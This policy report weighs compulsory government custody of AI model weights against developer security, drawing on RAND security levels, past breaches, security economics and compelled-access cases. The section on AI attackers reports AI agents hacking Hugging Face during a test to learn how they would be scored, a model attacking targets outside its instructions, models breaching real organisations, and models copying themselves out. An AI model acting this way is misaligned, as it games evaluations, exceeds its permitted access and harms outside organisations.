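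These levels are a rough guide, and nobody certifies compliance with them. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

The recommended limits on copying and access become stricter with each level. At SL3, the developer keeps its weights in a small number of centrally managed places, and researchers cannot make their own copies. Every authorised copy needs approval from several people, including an executive such as the head of security. No more than 50 people may work directly with the weights on an isolated network. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, but others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

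Compulsory deposit conflicts with RAND's advice. Under SL3, no outside service may access the weights, and under SL4, no third party may. SL5 also rules out any alternative way to retrieve an encryption key, so a developer that deposited only the key to its encrypted weights would still not meet it. RAND wrote for companies that choose their own security and did not examine a deposit required by law. A supporter of deposit could reply that an agency would be a much safer third party than the suppliers and contractors a third-party ban would mostly affect, but this holds only if the agency itself has SL4 security.

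A badly run depositary would create two weaknesses that the researchers warned about. One is an extra copy of the weights with weaker protection. In 2006, for example, a thief stole a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee kept records on 17.5 million people, though the authorities recovered it with the data apparently intact. The other is "break glass" access, which some organisations give to legal or compliance staff for emergencies. This particularly worried the researchers because it bypasses many defences at once and the people who have it may know little about technology.

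### Where developers stand in 2026

Most of what outsiders know about developers' security comes from the developers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) summarises two risk reports in which Anthropic claims protection against non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but not against states or sophisticated insiders. That puts the company near SL3, perhaps slightly below, since SL3 should stop insiders in general.

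Another developer, apparently Google DeepMind, bases its security recommendations on what a model can do. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the developer's framework recommends level 2 security for models that could give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recommends level 4 for models that can automate AI research, but stresses that the whole field would have to adopt that level. One developer's level 4 security does little good if a thief can take a similar model from a rival. These recommendations also don't show what security the developer has put in place.

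The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets minimum security requirements for developers that sign it. They must state which attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. They must also encrypt unreleased weights and keep an internal register of every device and location that holds them. The register helps the developer find stray copies without telling anyone else where they are. These requirements correspond roughly to RAND's SL3. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign.

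Outside assessments are less detailed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that security varies across the industry and may not withstand sophisticated attackers, and that some developers have made no public commitments on it. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a security researcher guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4, but acknowledged that no developer states its level publicly. Both assessments agree with what Anthropic reports about itself, but neither is based on an inspection.

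Dependable inspections may not exist yet. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what AI security most needs. Protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh in importance. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits. But the ranking came from the leaders consulted, and the lack of published audits supports it.

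No developer claims to meet SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from leading developers, wants to make that level available by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff vetting because these take years to prepare. An agency that wanted to run models at SL5 today would face the same wait.

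According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had confirmed and publicly documented a theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only modestly reassuring, since owners may not notice a theft. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted also said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Both leaks that RAND had counted by 2024 became public. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French developer Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. In both cases the weights leaked through someone the developer had given a copy, not from the developer's own servers. Neither company was guarding its model as a national secret, and an agency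 would presumably be more careful than a customer, but these two best-known leaks fit the critics' argument that extra copies add risk.

### Moving the file

The developer would have to get the weights to the custodian, which good security deliberately makes difficult. At Security Level 4 (SL4), hardware limits the total amount of data that can leave the protected systems, for example to 5% of the model's size per year. At that rate, transferring a full copy would take 20 years, so the developer would have to open a faster connection or send the weights on a drive.

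A thief who gained control of a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second could move a terabyte in about 13 minutes. The draft from Thiergart and colleagues requires encrypted physical media for any transfer above the limit, which is a safer method. If a courier carries the encrypted drive and the key travels separately, someone who robs the courier cannot read the file.

Couriers are practical for a few deposits a year, but less so if the law requires a new deposit whenever a model changes, because developers update their models often. Requiring deposits only for major versions could reduce the number of trips, but the agency would then hold a slightly different model from the one customers use.

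### A sealed copy and a working copy

After delivery, the risk depends mostly on what the depositary does with the file. It could lock an encrypted drive in a vault until a condition for release is met, or it could run the model to test it.

| | Sealed offline copy | Copy in use for tests |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the weights | Encrypted on a drive | Readable inside the processors |
| Connections | None | Links between machines, and some route out for results |
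| People involved | A few custodians, working in pairs | Custodians, engineers and testers, perhaps including contractors |
| Software open to attack | None while the drive stays in the vault | Operating systems, drivers and machine-learning libraries |
| Ways to steal it | Taking the drive and the key; corrupting custodians; intercepting a delivery | All of these, plus hacking, misuse of testers' accounts and data hidden in test results |

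Most of the 38 attack methods RAND lists would not work against a sealed copy. The main remaining threats are physical theft and dishonest staff, which governments have long experience guarding against. A sealed store could probably also manage with a much smaller security team than the roughly 100 people RAND recommends for a developer at SL4, because it has no business network to defend.

A working copy needs far more hardware. The 805-gigabyte DeepSeek model would need at least five Nvidia B200 processors, which have up to 192 gigabytes of memory each, and larger models need several linked servers. These machines must also run machine-learning software, and RAND thinks the popular packages would probably fail a strict security review because they depend on so many other programs. The depositary would most likely use the same software as the developer, with the same flaws.

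A testing agency has one advantage over the developer because it has no customers. A developer that serves millions of people must send out a lot of data every second, and a thief may try to hide pieces of the weights in it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme for checking a model's output, intended to make such covert copying take days or years instead of minutes or hours. An agency could slow a thief more simply by sending its test results through a very slow connection, since ten million words of results come to only about 60 megabytes.

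RAND gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example of a limit on outgoing data. At that speed, sending out the test results would take about six days, and sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. A 32-byte key would take less than a third of a second. Such limits therefore give strong protection to weights but almost none to keys.

The same difference in size matters for side-channel attacks, in which a spy works out secrets from a machine's electricity use, radio emissions or sound. Many experts told RAND that this method is too slow to extract a whole model. However, it is fast enough to extract the key that decrypts the model, so a depositary that keeps its weights encrypted needs another way to protect the key, such as a hardware security module.

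The limits also give less protection than dividing the model's size by the permitted rate suggests. A thief can often round off a model's weights, for instance from 16 bits each to 4, and still have a model that works well. This cuts the file to a quarter of its size. In some designs, a quarter of the weights might be enough to give him dangerous abilities. Together, these savings would cut the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model under SL4's example limit of 5% a year from 20 years to 15 months. RAND therefore advises developers to set their limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is. Some of the experts doubted that such limits can work without severely harming legitimate use. That objection is weaker for an agency, which mostly needs to send out test scores.

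### How other central stores have fared

The usual warning against central custody is the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which Abelson and colleagues cited in 2015. Intruders took background-check records on 21.5 million people. RAND calls it the largest breach of federal data ever and says it probably began with someone tricking staff into revealing valid login details. The records were extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service, yet the office kept them on ordinary unclassified systems. S. 2938 would not clearly prevent the Energy Department from storing weights the same way.

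Classified systems have also failed. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a software developer at the CIA, stole many of the agency's hacking tools, and WikiLeaks began publishing them in March 2017. An internal review estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It found that employees had shared administrators' passwords, the agency had no effective controls on removable drives, and nobody had noticed the theft until WikiLeaks announced it. The upper estimate is many times the size of the DeepSeek model, so size alone will not protect weights from an insider, even in a guarded building.

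The National Security Agency lost tools in the same period. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published them in 2016 and 2017, and other attackers used one to spread WannaCry, malicious software that infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. According to RAND, Chinese hackers had separately acquired another of the agency's tools at least four years before anyone found out. Many employees at both agencies needed the tools for their daily work. An agency that runs a model for tests would also have to give employees access to its copy, which would leave the copy more exposed than one stored on a drive in a vault.

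Other evidence favours classified storage. The Energy Department, which would receive weights under S. 2938, also keeps the country's nuclear weapons designs. When Russian intruders reached it through SolarWinds software in 2020, the department said the malicious code had affected only its business networks. In July 2025 hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to enter the department's nuclear weapons agency, and officials said they knew of no loss of classified information. In both cases the intruders entered connected systems but apparently not the isolated ones. These accounts come from the department itself, and a theft might go undiscovered for years.

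Isolation is also less reliable than it sounds. One expert told RAND that classified networks that should have no link to the internet made unintended contact with the outside about 300 times a year. The security company ESET counted 17 families of malware that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. Vaults can fail too. In 2000, two hard drives containing nuclear weapons data disappeared from a vault at the department's Los Alamos laboratory and turned up behind a photocopier some weeks later.

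Seized cryptocurrency shows how a government looks after keys. In October 2024 about $20 million left a wallet linked to the US government, and whoever took it returned most of the money within a day. Outside analysts spotted the transfer because the payment ledger is public. Outsiders would have no similar way to notice that someone had copied a model held by the depositary.

The website Hugging Face, where many organisations keep their models, is the nearest thing to a central store of weights, though anyone can download most of these models. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into it during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test would score them. The incident shows that a company that stores models for many others can be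 breached by an attacker with no particular interest in most of them.

Companies that hold only their own secrets have also lost them. Intruders got into Google in 2009 and into Microsoft's email more recently, and in 2023 an intruder read discussions on an internal OpenAI forum. Like the earlier signing-key cases, these incidents don't show how often either side fails, but they suggest that how an organisation stores a secret matters more than whether the organisation is public or private. Most of the worst losses involved data that many people could access in their ordinary work.

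### When the attacker is an AI system

AI systems have become much better at hacking, which weakens every estimate from 2024. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations, with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its instructions, corrupting software or a service that the targets relied on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

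Models this capable may let criminal groups use methods that once required an intelligence agency. If so, security that met SL3 in 2024 would no longer stop all the attackers it was meant to stop. Developers can use their newest models to find and fix flaws, often before a custodial agency has access to the same models. An agency that is slow to update its software would fall further behind. A drive in a vault has no connection for an AI system to attack, so the advantage of a sealed copy over a working one is growing.

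A model may itself break into the custodian's systems while being tested. In July 2026, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. These were containment failures, not thefts of weights. But an agency that tests hacking skills has to give the model tools and let it attempt break-ins, while the machines beside it hold the weights. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat, and leave specific defences against it to later drafts.

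### What an agency could lend to a developer

A government has strengths that no company can match. It can investigate people's backgrounds with legal powers that employers lack, has classified knowledge of what foreign spies are attempting, and already owns shielded buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5. Gekker and colleagues conclude that AI companies face threats from states that none of them can handle alone.

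None of these strengths requires the government to hold the weights. The presidential memorandum of 5 June already orders support for developers, and an agency could add staff vetting and help with secure buildings. Gekker and colleagues include government partnerships with developers among their ten most important priorities, and the wider plan covers shared intelligence and staff vetting. Depositing weights with a central party is not among the ten, but this is weak evidence against the idea because the people they consulted may not have considered it.

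The need to protect know-how strengthens the case for helping developers directly. In its 2026 report on know-how, RAND notes that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. A leak from a depositary could therefore expose some of a developer's techniques as well as the model itself. Storing weights elsewhere would also do nothing to protect the know-how that stays with the developer.

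A central custodian would most likely protect a retired model better than the developer, once the developer has deleted its own copies. A developer at SL2 or SL3 that keeps an old but dangerous model on its servers exposes it to most of the 38 methods, while an encrypted drive in a well-run classified vault would be exposed to only a few.

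## How does compulsion change what operators do?

An operator can respond to a deposit law by changing how much it spends on its own security, or by arranging its business so that the law does not apply. Nobody has observed either response to a law requiring the deposit of weights, so the evidence comes from economic models and from companies that had to report data breaches or give governments access to encrypted data.

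### How much security is worth buying

Each extra dollar of security usually prevents less theft than the dollar before it, so a profit-seeking company stops well short of perfect protection. According to *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), the company should estimate the chance of a breach and the loss it would cause, then spend until another dollar of security would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar. The paper studies two broad families of curves relating security spending to the chance of a breach. For both, the best amount to spend is never more than 37% of the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing extra.

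Suppose a theft of its weights would cost a developer $1,000 million, and the yearly chance of theft depends on its yearly spending z, in millions of dollars:

p(z) = 0.2e^(−0.05z)

With no spending, the chance of a loss is 20% and the expected loss is $200 million. Each further $1 million removes about 5% of the remaining chance, p, which saves the developer about 1,000 × 0.05 × p, or 50p, in millions of dollars. The developer should stop spending when 50p equals 1, which happens when p is 2%. Reaching that point costs about $46 million, or 23% of the original expected loss.

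This amount is best for the developer but may be far too little for everyone else. Gordon and Loeb excluded national assets and catastrophic losses from their model, and the theft of a dangerous AI model could involve both. A developer has little reason to count harm to strangers unless a law makes it pay. If the harm to everyone came to $10 billion, the best spending would be $92 million, and the chance of theft would fall to 0.2%. That gap is a good argument for compelling developers to do more through a custody rule or a fine, but not for escrow, because depositing a copy does not make the developer bear any more of the harm.

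Gordon and Loeb also found that a company may do best to spend little on an extremely vulnerable secret, because protecting it would cost too much. A developer might reason the same way if it expected foreign spies to get its weights whatever it did.

### Spending when someone else can also leak

In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) asked whether companies protect themselves adequately when part of their risk depends on what others do. Their main example is an airline deciding whether to screen its passengers' bags. This screening misses bags transferred from other airlines' flights, and a bomb reached Pan Am flight 103 in such a bag in 1988.

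In Kunreuther and Heal's two-airline example, an airline that does not screen bags has a 0.2 chance of losing 1,000 to a bomb in one of its own bags. If the other airline does not screen either, there is also a 0.1 chance of the same loss from a transferred bag. Screening costs 185. It reduces an airline's expected loss by 200 if the other airline screens, but by only 180 if the other does not, because a bomb may still arrive in a transferred bag. Screening is therefore worth buying only if the other airline also screens. This makes two outcomes stable, one where both airlines screen and one where neither does, because neither airline gains by changing its decision alone.

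A depositary puts the developer in a similar position. With the same figures, a developer would pay $185 million to make its own copy completely safe only if it thought the depositary's yearly chance of a leak was below 7.5%. An agency that let developers inspect its vault might therefore persuade them to protect their own copies better.

Most developers choose how much to spend, not whether to spend, so the effect on them is milder. If the earlier example also includes a depositary with a 10% chance of leaking, the developer's extra spending makes a difference only when the depositary does not leak. The developer therefore stops increasing its spending when 0.9 × 50p equals 1. If doubt over whose copy leaked also lets the developer escape half of its expected loss, it stops when 0.5 × 0.9 × 50p equals 1.

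| | Developer's spending | Chance of theft from the developer | Total chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deposit | $46 million | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Deposit, same spending as before | $46 million | 2.0% | 11.8% |
| Deposit, developer adjusts its spending | $44 million | 2.2% | 12.0% |
| Deposit, and developer escapes half the loss | $30 million | 4.4% | 14.0% |

In this example, the extra copy adds the most risk, at 9.8 percentage points. Unclear liability adds 2 points. Developers also spend less on protecting weights that someone else might leak, but this adds only 0.2 points.

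The order of these effects changes if the depositary is well guarded. With a 1% chance of a leak, as in most of the earlier examples, the extra copy adds about 1 point and discouraged spending adds almost nothing, while blurred liability still adds 2. The depositary could then do more harm by weakening the developer's sense of responsibility than by leaking.

### Doubt over whose copy leaked

It is only a guess that doubt about which copy leaked would halve the developer's loss. A rival that obtains the weights from either copy will take some of the developer's customers, so doubt mostly reduces damages, fines and blame. If those are a small part of what the developer fears, its security spending will hardly change. But they are also the main way a developer pays for harm to the public, which it already tends to ignore.

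In theory, the courts could solve the problem by making each party pay for the damage it causes. Kunreuther and Heal agree that this would give everyone the right incentive, but note that the cause can be hard to find. Investigators of the Pan Am bombing needed many months of forensic work to identify the bag and its origin, even with wreckage to examine, and someone who copies a file may leave no evidence. Kunreuther and Heal conclude that the cost of such disputes favours letting each party bear its own losses unless there is a clear case of negligence. They also note that an insurer normally pays its own client regardless of who caused the loss, whereas a single insurer covering everyone would have a reason to make them all improve their security. A single insurer could cover a depositary and its developers in this way.

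A developer might mark the deposited copy so that a stolen file could be traced to it, for example by changing many of the weights by amounts too small to affect the model's answers. The mark helps only if the stolen file is found, and a thief might disturb it by fine-tuning the model. The depositary could also object that the developer made the marked copy and might have leaked it on purpose, much as either holder of a shared signing key can blame the other.

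Fines for poor security avoid this argument, because an inspector can see how a company guards its weights without knowing where a leak began. The fines may not need to be large. In the two-airline example, any fine above 5 would make an airline screen its bags even if the other one did not. A fine that small is enough because screening was already almost worth the money. A developer that was spending half of what the public interest required would need a much larger fine.

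### Ways around the duty

In the example where the depositary's risk is 10%, the deposit raises the developer's combined yearly spending and expected loss from $66 million to $164 million. The developer would therefore gain by paying up to $98 million a year to avoid it. If the depositary's risk is 1%, avoiding the deposit is worth only about $10 million a year, so developers should also be more cooperative when the depositary is more secure.

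The easiest way for operators to comply is to meet the written standard and do no more. Payment card companies, for example, require shops to follow a detailed security standard. The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and about two months later thieves broke in and began copying the card numbers of some 40 million customers. One case cannot show that the standard was useless, since shops without it might have done worse. But a requirement to deposit weights and keys is even easier to meet without being secure, because a developer could deliver every file on time and still leave its own servers badly protected.

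Companies may also fail to make required reports. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers, and the company paid them $100,000 and kept quiet for a year. A jury later convicted its head of security of obstructing federal investigators. The Kansas City Fed (2016) suggested that breach-notification laws might need oversight to make companies comply. The temptation may be greater with weights, because thefts are easy to miss. The FRONTIER Act's reporting deadline would start only once a developer had learned enough to believe that a theft had occurred, so a developer that searched less thoroughly would have less to report. This is conjecture, as no such duty has yet produced enough cases to study.

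A law that applies above a certain amount of training computation gives developers a reason to stay below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that developers could do this partly through how they count computation. A developer might use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed training run from a saved point, and it is unclear how much of that computation should count. A capable model can also fall well below the threshold. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many leading models of its time in mathematics and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used fewer than the 10²⁶ operations that a Californian bill had proposed as its threshold. S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act use the same number.

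Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a threshold for regulating models gives developers an incentive to stay below it. They offer no data on developers' behaviour, but firms respond similarly to other laws. French firms take on many extra duties when they reach 50 employees, and the number of firms drops sharply at that size. The largest AI developers are less able to stay below a threshold because they compete by training bigger models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most powerful models to exceed any threshold drawn today. The incentive therefore probably matters most for smaller developers and smaller models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the rules to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research. That spending is harder to disguise, although a company could still try to divide it among subsidiaries.

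Moving abroad is a more drastic response, and no leading American developer is known to have done it to escape a custody law. A developer would have to leave behind data centres and many of its staff, and take its weights out of the country, which the government could try to stop with export controls. A company that has not yet built its data centres could more easily choose another country.

Developers could also escape some requirements by publishing their weights. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require developers to protect only weights they have not published. S. 2938 closes this route in part by banning publication until the developer has complied. Publishing is most plausible for a company that earns its money from something else, such as chips or advertising, because a developer that sells access to its model would be giving its product away. It would be the worst response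 for security, since anyone could then have the weights.

### How Apple and Telegram responded

Companies can also redesign a product so that they have no key to hand over. Apple did this with Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature of its iCloud storage service. The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* explains that the feature generates and keeps the encryption keys on users' devices, so Apple cannot read the stored data even if it receives a lawful request.

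In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access, when it had a warrant, to data that users had protected with an end-to-end encryption feature. The order covered users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. In February Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain rather than build a way into it. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* lists device backups, photos, notes and voice memos among the data that lost the extra protection. Under its standard protection, Apple holds the keys to these and can answer legal requests for them. Messages, passwords and health data are still end-to-end encrypted by default.

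The Record observes that Apple appears to have effectively complied, since the government wanted it to keep the ability to read the data. Apple deposited no key with the government, but it now held secrets that had previously existed only on customers' devices, so one intruder at Apple might reach many customers' data. The size of the added risk is unknown, and nobody has publicly linked a theft to the change. The feature was optional, so customers who had never turned it on lost no protection they were using.

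Apple challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance. The government argued that even confirming the case would damage national security, but the tribunal named both parties in its April judgment (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2025). The tribunal dismissed the case in October 2025 because circumstances had changed. The government had reportedly replaced the order with one that covered only British users, after objections from the US government.

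Apple filed another challenge in 2026. In November the tribunal ruled that the government could no longer refuse to confirm the notice. The News International's *UK tribunal confirms government order requiring access to Apple data* quotes the tribunal's finding that the government had not established that disclosure would harm national security. The feature remains unavailable in Britain, and TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order* reports that a final hearing is expected in 2027. For almost two years, customers have had weaker protection because of a notice whose existence officials would not confirm. Such secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to learn how compulsion affects security.

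In 2017 Russia's security service demanded the means to decrypt messages from six Telegram accounts in a terrorism investigation, and Telegram openly refused. It said that it had no keys to its "secret chats", which exist only on users' devices, and would not help with the rest. A court fined it 800,000 roubles, then about $14,000. In April 2018 Russia began blocking the service, which also cut off millions of Amazon and Google internet addresses. Telegram kept working for many users, and Russia lifted the ban in June 2020. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2024 that the legal duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate, because complying would weaken encryption for all users.

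Telegram could refuse partly because it had little in Russia for the authorities to seize. Apple was more exposed in Britain, where it sells phones and runs shops. An American AI developer is even more exposed to its own government, which can reach its offices, computers and most of its senior staff. It also cannot copy Apple's original design, because it needs the weights to run the model. For developers of large models, open refusal therefore seems less likely than a lawsuit or grudging compliance.

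### What reporting laws achieved

Compulsion can also make operators more careful. A developer that has to register its models must first list them, and may discover copies it had forgotten. A manager who has to sign an annual security statement has a personal reason to check whether it is true. These effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them for model weights.

The closest case with measured effects is a law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data has been stolen. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, compared American states as they adopted such laws at different times, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

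An earlier version of the paper by Romanosky and colleagues, which put the reduction at 5.7%, describes two ways the laws could work. People who receive a warning can freeze their credit or close an account, and companies can improve their security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending warnings. The estimate combines both effects. Nobody can freeze a stolen model, so only the second effect has a close counterpart for weights, and the benefit for weights could be smaller than the estimate.

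A law that makes companies report breaches will increase the number of reported breaches even if thefts fall, so comparing counts from before and after the law does not show whether it reduced theft. Likewise, if Congress makes developers report thefts of weights, a rise in reported thefts during the first year would reveal little about whether security had improved.

The effect of a reporting law depends on its details. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* reports newer research by Aniket Kesari, who compared states that adopted particular rules with weighted combinations of other states. Telling consumers about breaches had only a small effect, as did letting them sue. Rules that made companies notify a state regulator reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that also required notice of low-risk breaches increased those reports by 4%,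 perhaps because people stop reading warnings when they get too many. States that narrowed the exemption for encrypted data had lower rates of identity theft, which suggests that some companies had been relying on the exemption without protecting their customers well.

Kesari's results support reporting serious failures to a regulator, as the FRONTIER Act would require for weights. They don't support depositing the data itself, which none of the state laws required. Studies of identity theft mostly concern criminals who want to use many people's details quickly. But a foreign intelligence service that copies a model may keep the theft secret, so even a well-designed law may produce few reports.

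Public reporting can change behaviour when it lets outsiders compare companies. Romanosky and colleagues cite research on the US register of toxic emissions, which found that the firms whose share prices fell most when the figures were published later cut their emissions the most. Investors react less to data breaches. Another study they cite found that share prices fell by an average of 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, and the effect did not last. A register that listed only developers' names would give investors nothing to compare.

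These benefits can offset the risk a depositary adds only if they cut the developer's own risk by at least as much. An annual audit that made the developer in the earlier example spend $60 million instead of $46 million would halve its risk to about 1%, which would only just offset a 1% risk at the depositary.

### What the depositary has to lose

A depositary will also spend too little on security if other people bear the losses from a leak. A private escrow agent can lose no more than it owns, and its contract will often limit its liability to less. If it faced the same curve as the developer in the example, an agent with less than $100 million at stake would save money by spending nothing extra on security. DigiNotar's bankruptcy did not compensate the people whose connections the intruder's certificates had exposed. A law could require private depositaries to carry insurance, which would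 give insurers a reason to inspect them, but few insurers would offer enough cover for the most valuable models.

A government agency cannot go bankrupt, but a developer might struggle to get compensation from it. S. 2938 imposes no security duty on the Energy Department that a developer could accuse it of breaching. American law allows some negligence claims against the government but exempts many discretionary decisions by officials, which might include how to secure a building or network. In a 1984 case brought by Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it reveals trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential. It is uncertain whether that ruling would help a developer if a spy stole its weights from an agency, because the agency would not have chosen to reveal them.

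Even when victims win compensation, the agency's managers do not pay it. The 2022 settlement over the Office of Personnel Management breach was $63 million, about $3 for each person whose background-check records the intruders took, and taxpayers paid nearly all of it. The office's director did resign soon after the breach became public, so officials have something to lose. But fear for their jobs could lead them to hide a leak as well as prevent one. A duty to tell the developer promptly would make hiding a leak riskier.

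### Leverage over release

Developers may also fear that an official with custody of their weights could influence when they release a model or what it will do. The June 2026 export controls gave the US government such influence even though it held no weights.

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could access its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. As Khawam notes, this applied to people inside the United States as well as abroad. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to a law firm's account on Mondaq (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after negotiations it did not make public.

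The law firm considers this the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to leading AI models. Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court, and it changed its privacy policy so it could collect information about users' citizenship. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government because its Canadian staff had lost access.

Five Democratic senators criticised the episode in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) dated 3 August. They accepted that the security concern might have been real, but wrote that the department had not disclosed it at the time and that people later described it as a narrow finding about how to bypass the model's safeguards. They warned that if such interventions are unpredictable, developers may delay releases or move resources away from their most advanced work, and customers may choose Chinese models. They pointed out that one Chinese laboratory's share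 price roughly doubled after the suspension. This is weak evidence of what customers will do, since a share price reflects investors' hopes and can move on other news.

The senators also asked under what authority officials had told developers to change a model while threatening export controls. None of the offices that received the letter immediately replied, according to CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* (2026). Neither the letter nor the law firm's account suggests that Anthropic had to surrender its weights, so the episode does not show how well the government would protect deposited weights.

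Custody could still add to that power. Because of S. 2938's ban on release, a disagreement over which files the department needs could delay a launch. A government with a copy of the weights might also be able to run the model over the developer's objections. Mondaq describes a dispute in which the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to restrict uses of its models, including fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance. A developer can at least try to enforce such limits by cutting off access while the weights stay on its own servers, but not once the government has its own copy.

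A depositary that wants to use a model has a reason to guard it less strictly, because a copy locked in a vault can't be used for daily work. Its staff may want to store the weights on networked computers and keep them after the tests end. Congress could reduce this conflict by banning any use beyond the stated tests and choosing a depositary with no other use for the models. The Energy Department would be an awkward choice because its laboratories use AI in their own research.

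## What does compulsion achieve that voluntary custody does not?

A developer that picks its own escrow agent can avoid one whose staff want to use the model, and can switch to another if security slips. Software companies have used voluntary escrow for their code for decades. The case for mandatory escrow therefore depends on what voluntary escrow fails to achieve, and on whether a less demanding legal requirement could achieve it instead.

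### Escrow by choice

Customers usually seek software escrow because they worry that a supplier will go out of business. Suppose a bank buys a program to run its payments. The bank cannot maintain the program without the source code, the version programmers write and edit, and the supplier does not want to hand that over. The two sign an agreement with an escrow company, and the supplier deposits the code and updates the deposit after major releases. The escrow company checks that the files are complete and, for a higher fee, may build a working program from them. If the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the software, the escrow company releases the code to the bank, usually for the bank's own use only.

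The same kind of contract can cover an AI model. A useful deposit would contain the weights, the code and settings needed to run them, and a description of the hardware. A customer that wanted to retrain the model would also need the training data. Such a contract makes most sense for a specialised model from a small supplier. A leading developer has less reason to agree, since the deposit would contain its most valuable asset and its customers can usually switch to a rival's model.

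Companies also keep their own backups, such as spare keys to their encrypted files, without involving anyone else. Anthropic made a similar public promise about weights in November 2025. It pledged in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The stated reasons include research on old models, users who value a particular model and, more speculatively, the welfare of the models. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that he had seen nothing as extensive from other laboratories.

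Anthropic has promised not to delete retired models, so their weights could still be stolen, though keeping them offline would reduce that risk. The promise does not create a second custodian, and it lapses if the company fails, which is when an outside copy would be most useful.

### What choice does for security, and where it fails

A depositor who can choose a custodian can inspect its security before signing and insist on prompt notice of a breach, deletion on request and compensation for a leak. An escrow company known for letting clients' files be stolen will lose business, a threat that an agency named in a statute does not face. That threat is weaker when thieves can copy secrets unnoticed, because clients may never learn of the theft, and those who leave cannot easily confirm that the old custodian has deleted everything.

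A mandate covers careless developers, who would not pay for custody voluntarily. The companies that choose to pay for good custody are mostly those that already take security seriously. This also makes voluntary schemes look more effective than they are. If depositors suffer fewer thefts than other companies, it may be because they were more careful to begin with.

Even careful developers tend to ignore harm to strangers when they set their security budgets. Competition may lower their spending further, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025). Developers in a race may see security as a delay, and may be less willing to pay for it if they think their rivals are not paying. But the report also notes that many leading developers have the money and expertise to protect themselves, and that several have published security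 plans. These plans differ in the capabilities that trigger stronger protection and in the measures the developers promise.

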